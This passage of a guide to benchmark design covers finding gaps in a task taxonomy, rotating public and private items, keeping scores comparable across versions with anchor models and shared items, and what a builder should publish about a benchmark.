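To find missing cells, a builder can adapt a method used for training data. Chen and colleagues say they judged by meaning which subjects their training data covered thinly, and directed their experts to write about those. This is the developer's own account. For a benchmark, software could place items and real requests on the same map, with similar texts close together, and the builder could look for areas with many requests and few items. The requests are essential because an area without items may be work that nobody does.

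### Rotating items and keeping scores comparable

Sun and colleagues published 150 of the 1,490 task instances in *Agents' Last Exam*, the Berkeley-led benchmark of computer use, and kept most of the others private. They plan to move private instances into the public set periodically as they retire old public ones. Developers can study the public tasks, but training on them won't raise a model's score on the private ones unless the model learns something general. The project will also add new workflows and industries to the pool.

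Rotation protects the benchmark from leaked answers, but it makes scores from different dates harder to compare. Suppose a model scores 70% on the first version of the hospital's benchmark and 64% on the second. The model hasn't changed, so the new items must be harder. If a newer model scores 72% on the second version, it is eight points ahead of the old model on the same items, but comparing its score with the old model's 70% would show a gain of only two points.

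The builder should therefore run several older models on every new version. Developers sometimes withdraw commercial models, so at least some of the older models should be ones the builder can download and keep. Carrying some private items over from one version to the next also helps, because the builder can then compare a new model's answers on those items with the recorded answers of a model that is no longer available. The shared items should cover every cell that the new version keeps, or the comparison will describe only part of the benchmark.

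Changes to cells or weights can also move the overall score, so the builder can publish one version's score under both the old and the new structure. If the builder assigned a new major version number whenever cells or weights changed, and a minor one when items were replaced, readers could see which scores are directly comparable.

An apparent change in use could come from a change in how the usage data were produced. OpenAI's Signals went from version 1.0 to 3.0 during 2026, and Anthropic changed its sampling and added a classifier for outputs in its June report. A builder with access to the original requests should relabel an older sample with the new method before revising the taxonomy.

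### What to publish

Outsiders can check a taxonomy only if they can see how the builder arrived at it. A useful release would contain:

- the full list of cells, including the empty ones, with a definition and the number of items for each
- the target, with its source, dates and unit of counting
- the distance from the target, and the share of use in empty cells or outside the list
- the rules or prompts for assigning items and requests to cells, and how often people agreed with the results
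- the weights and the reasons for them
- every change since the last version, with its date and trigger
- the results of any predictive checks, including those in which the benchmark failed

None of this reveals the answer to a private item, so keeping items private is no reason to withhold it. The builder can also publish items after retiring them, so that readers can judge whether the items in a cell called "referral letter" really required writing one.
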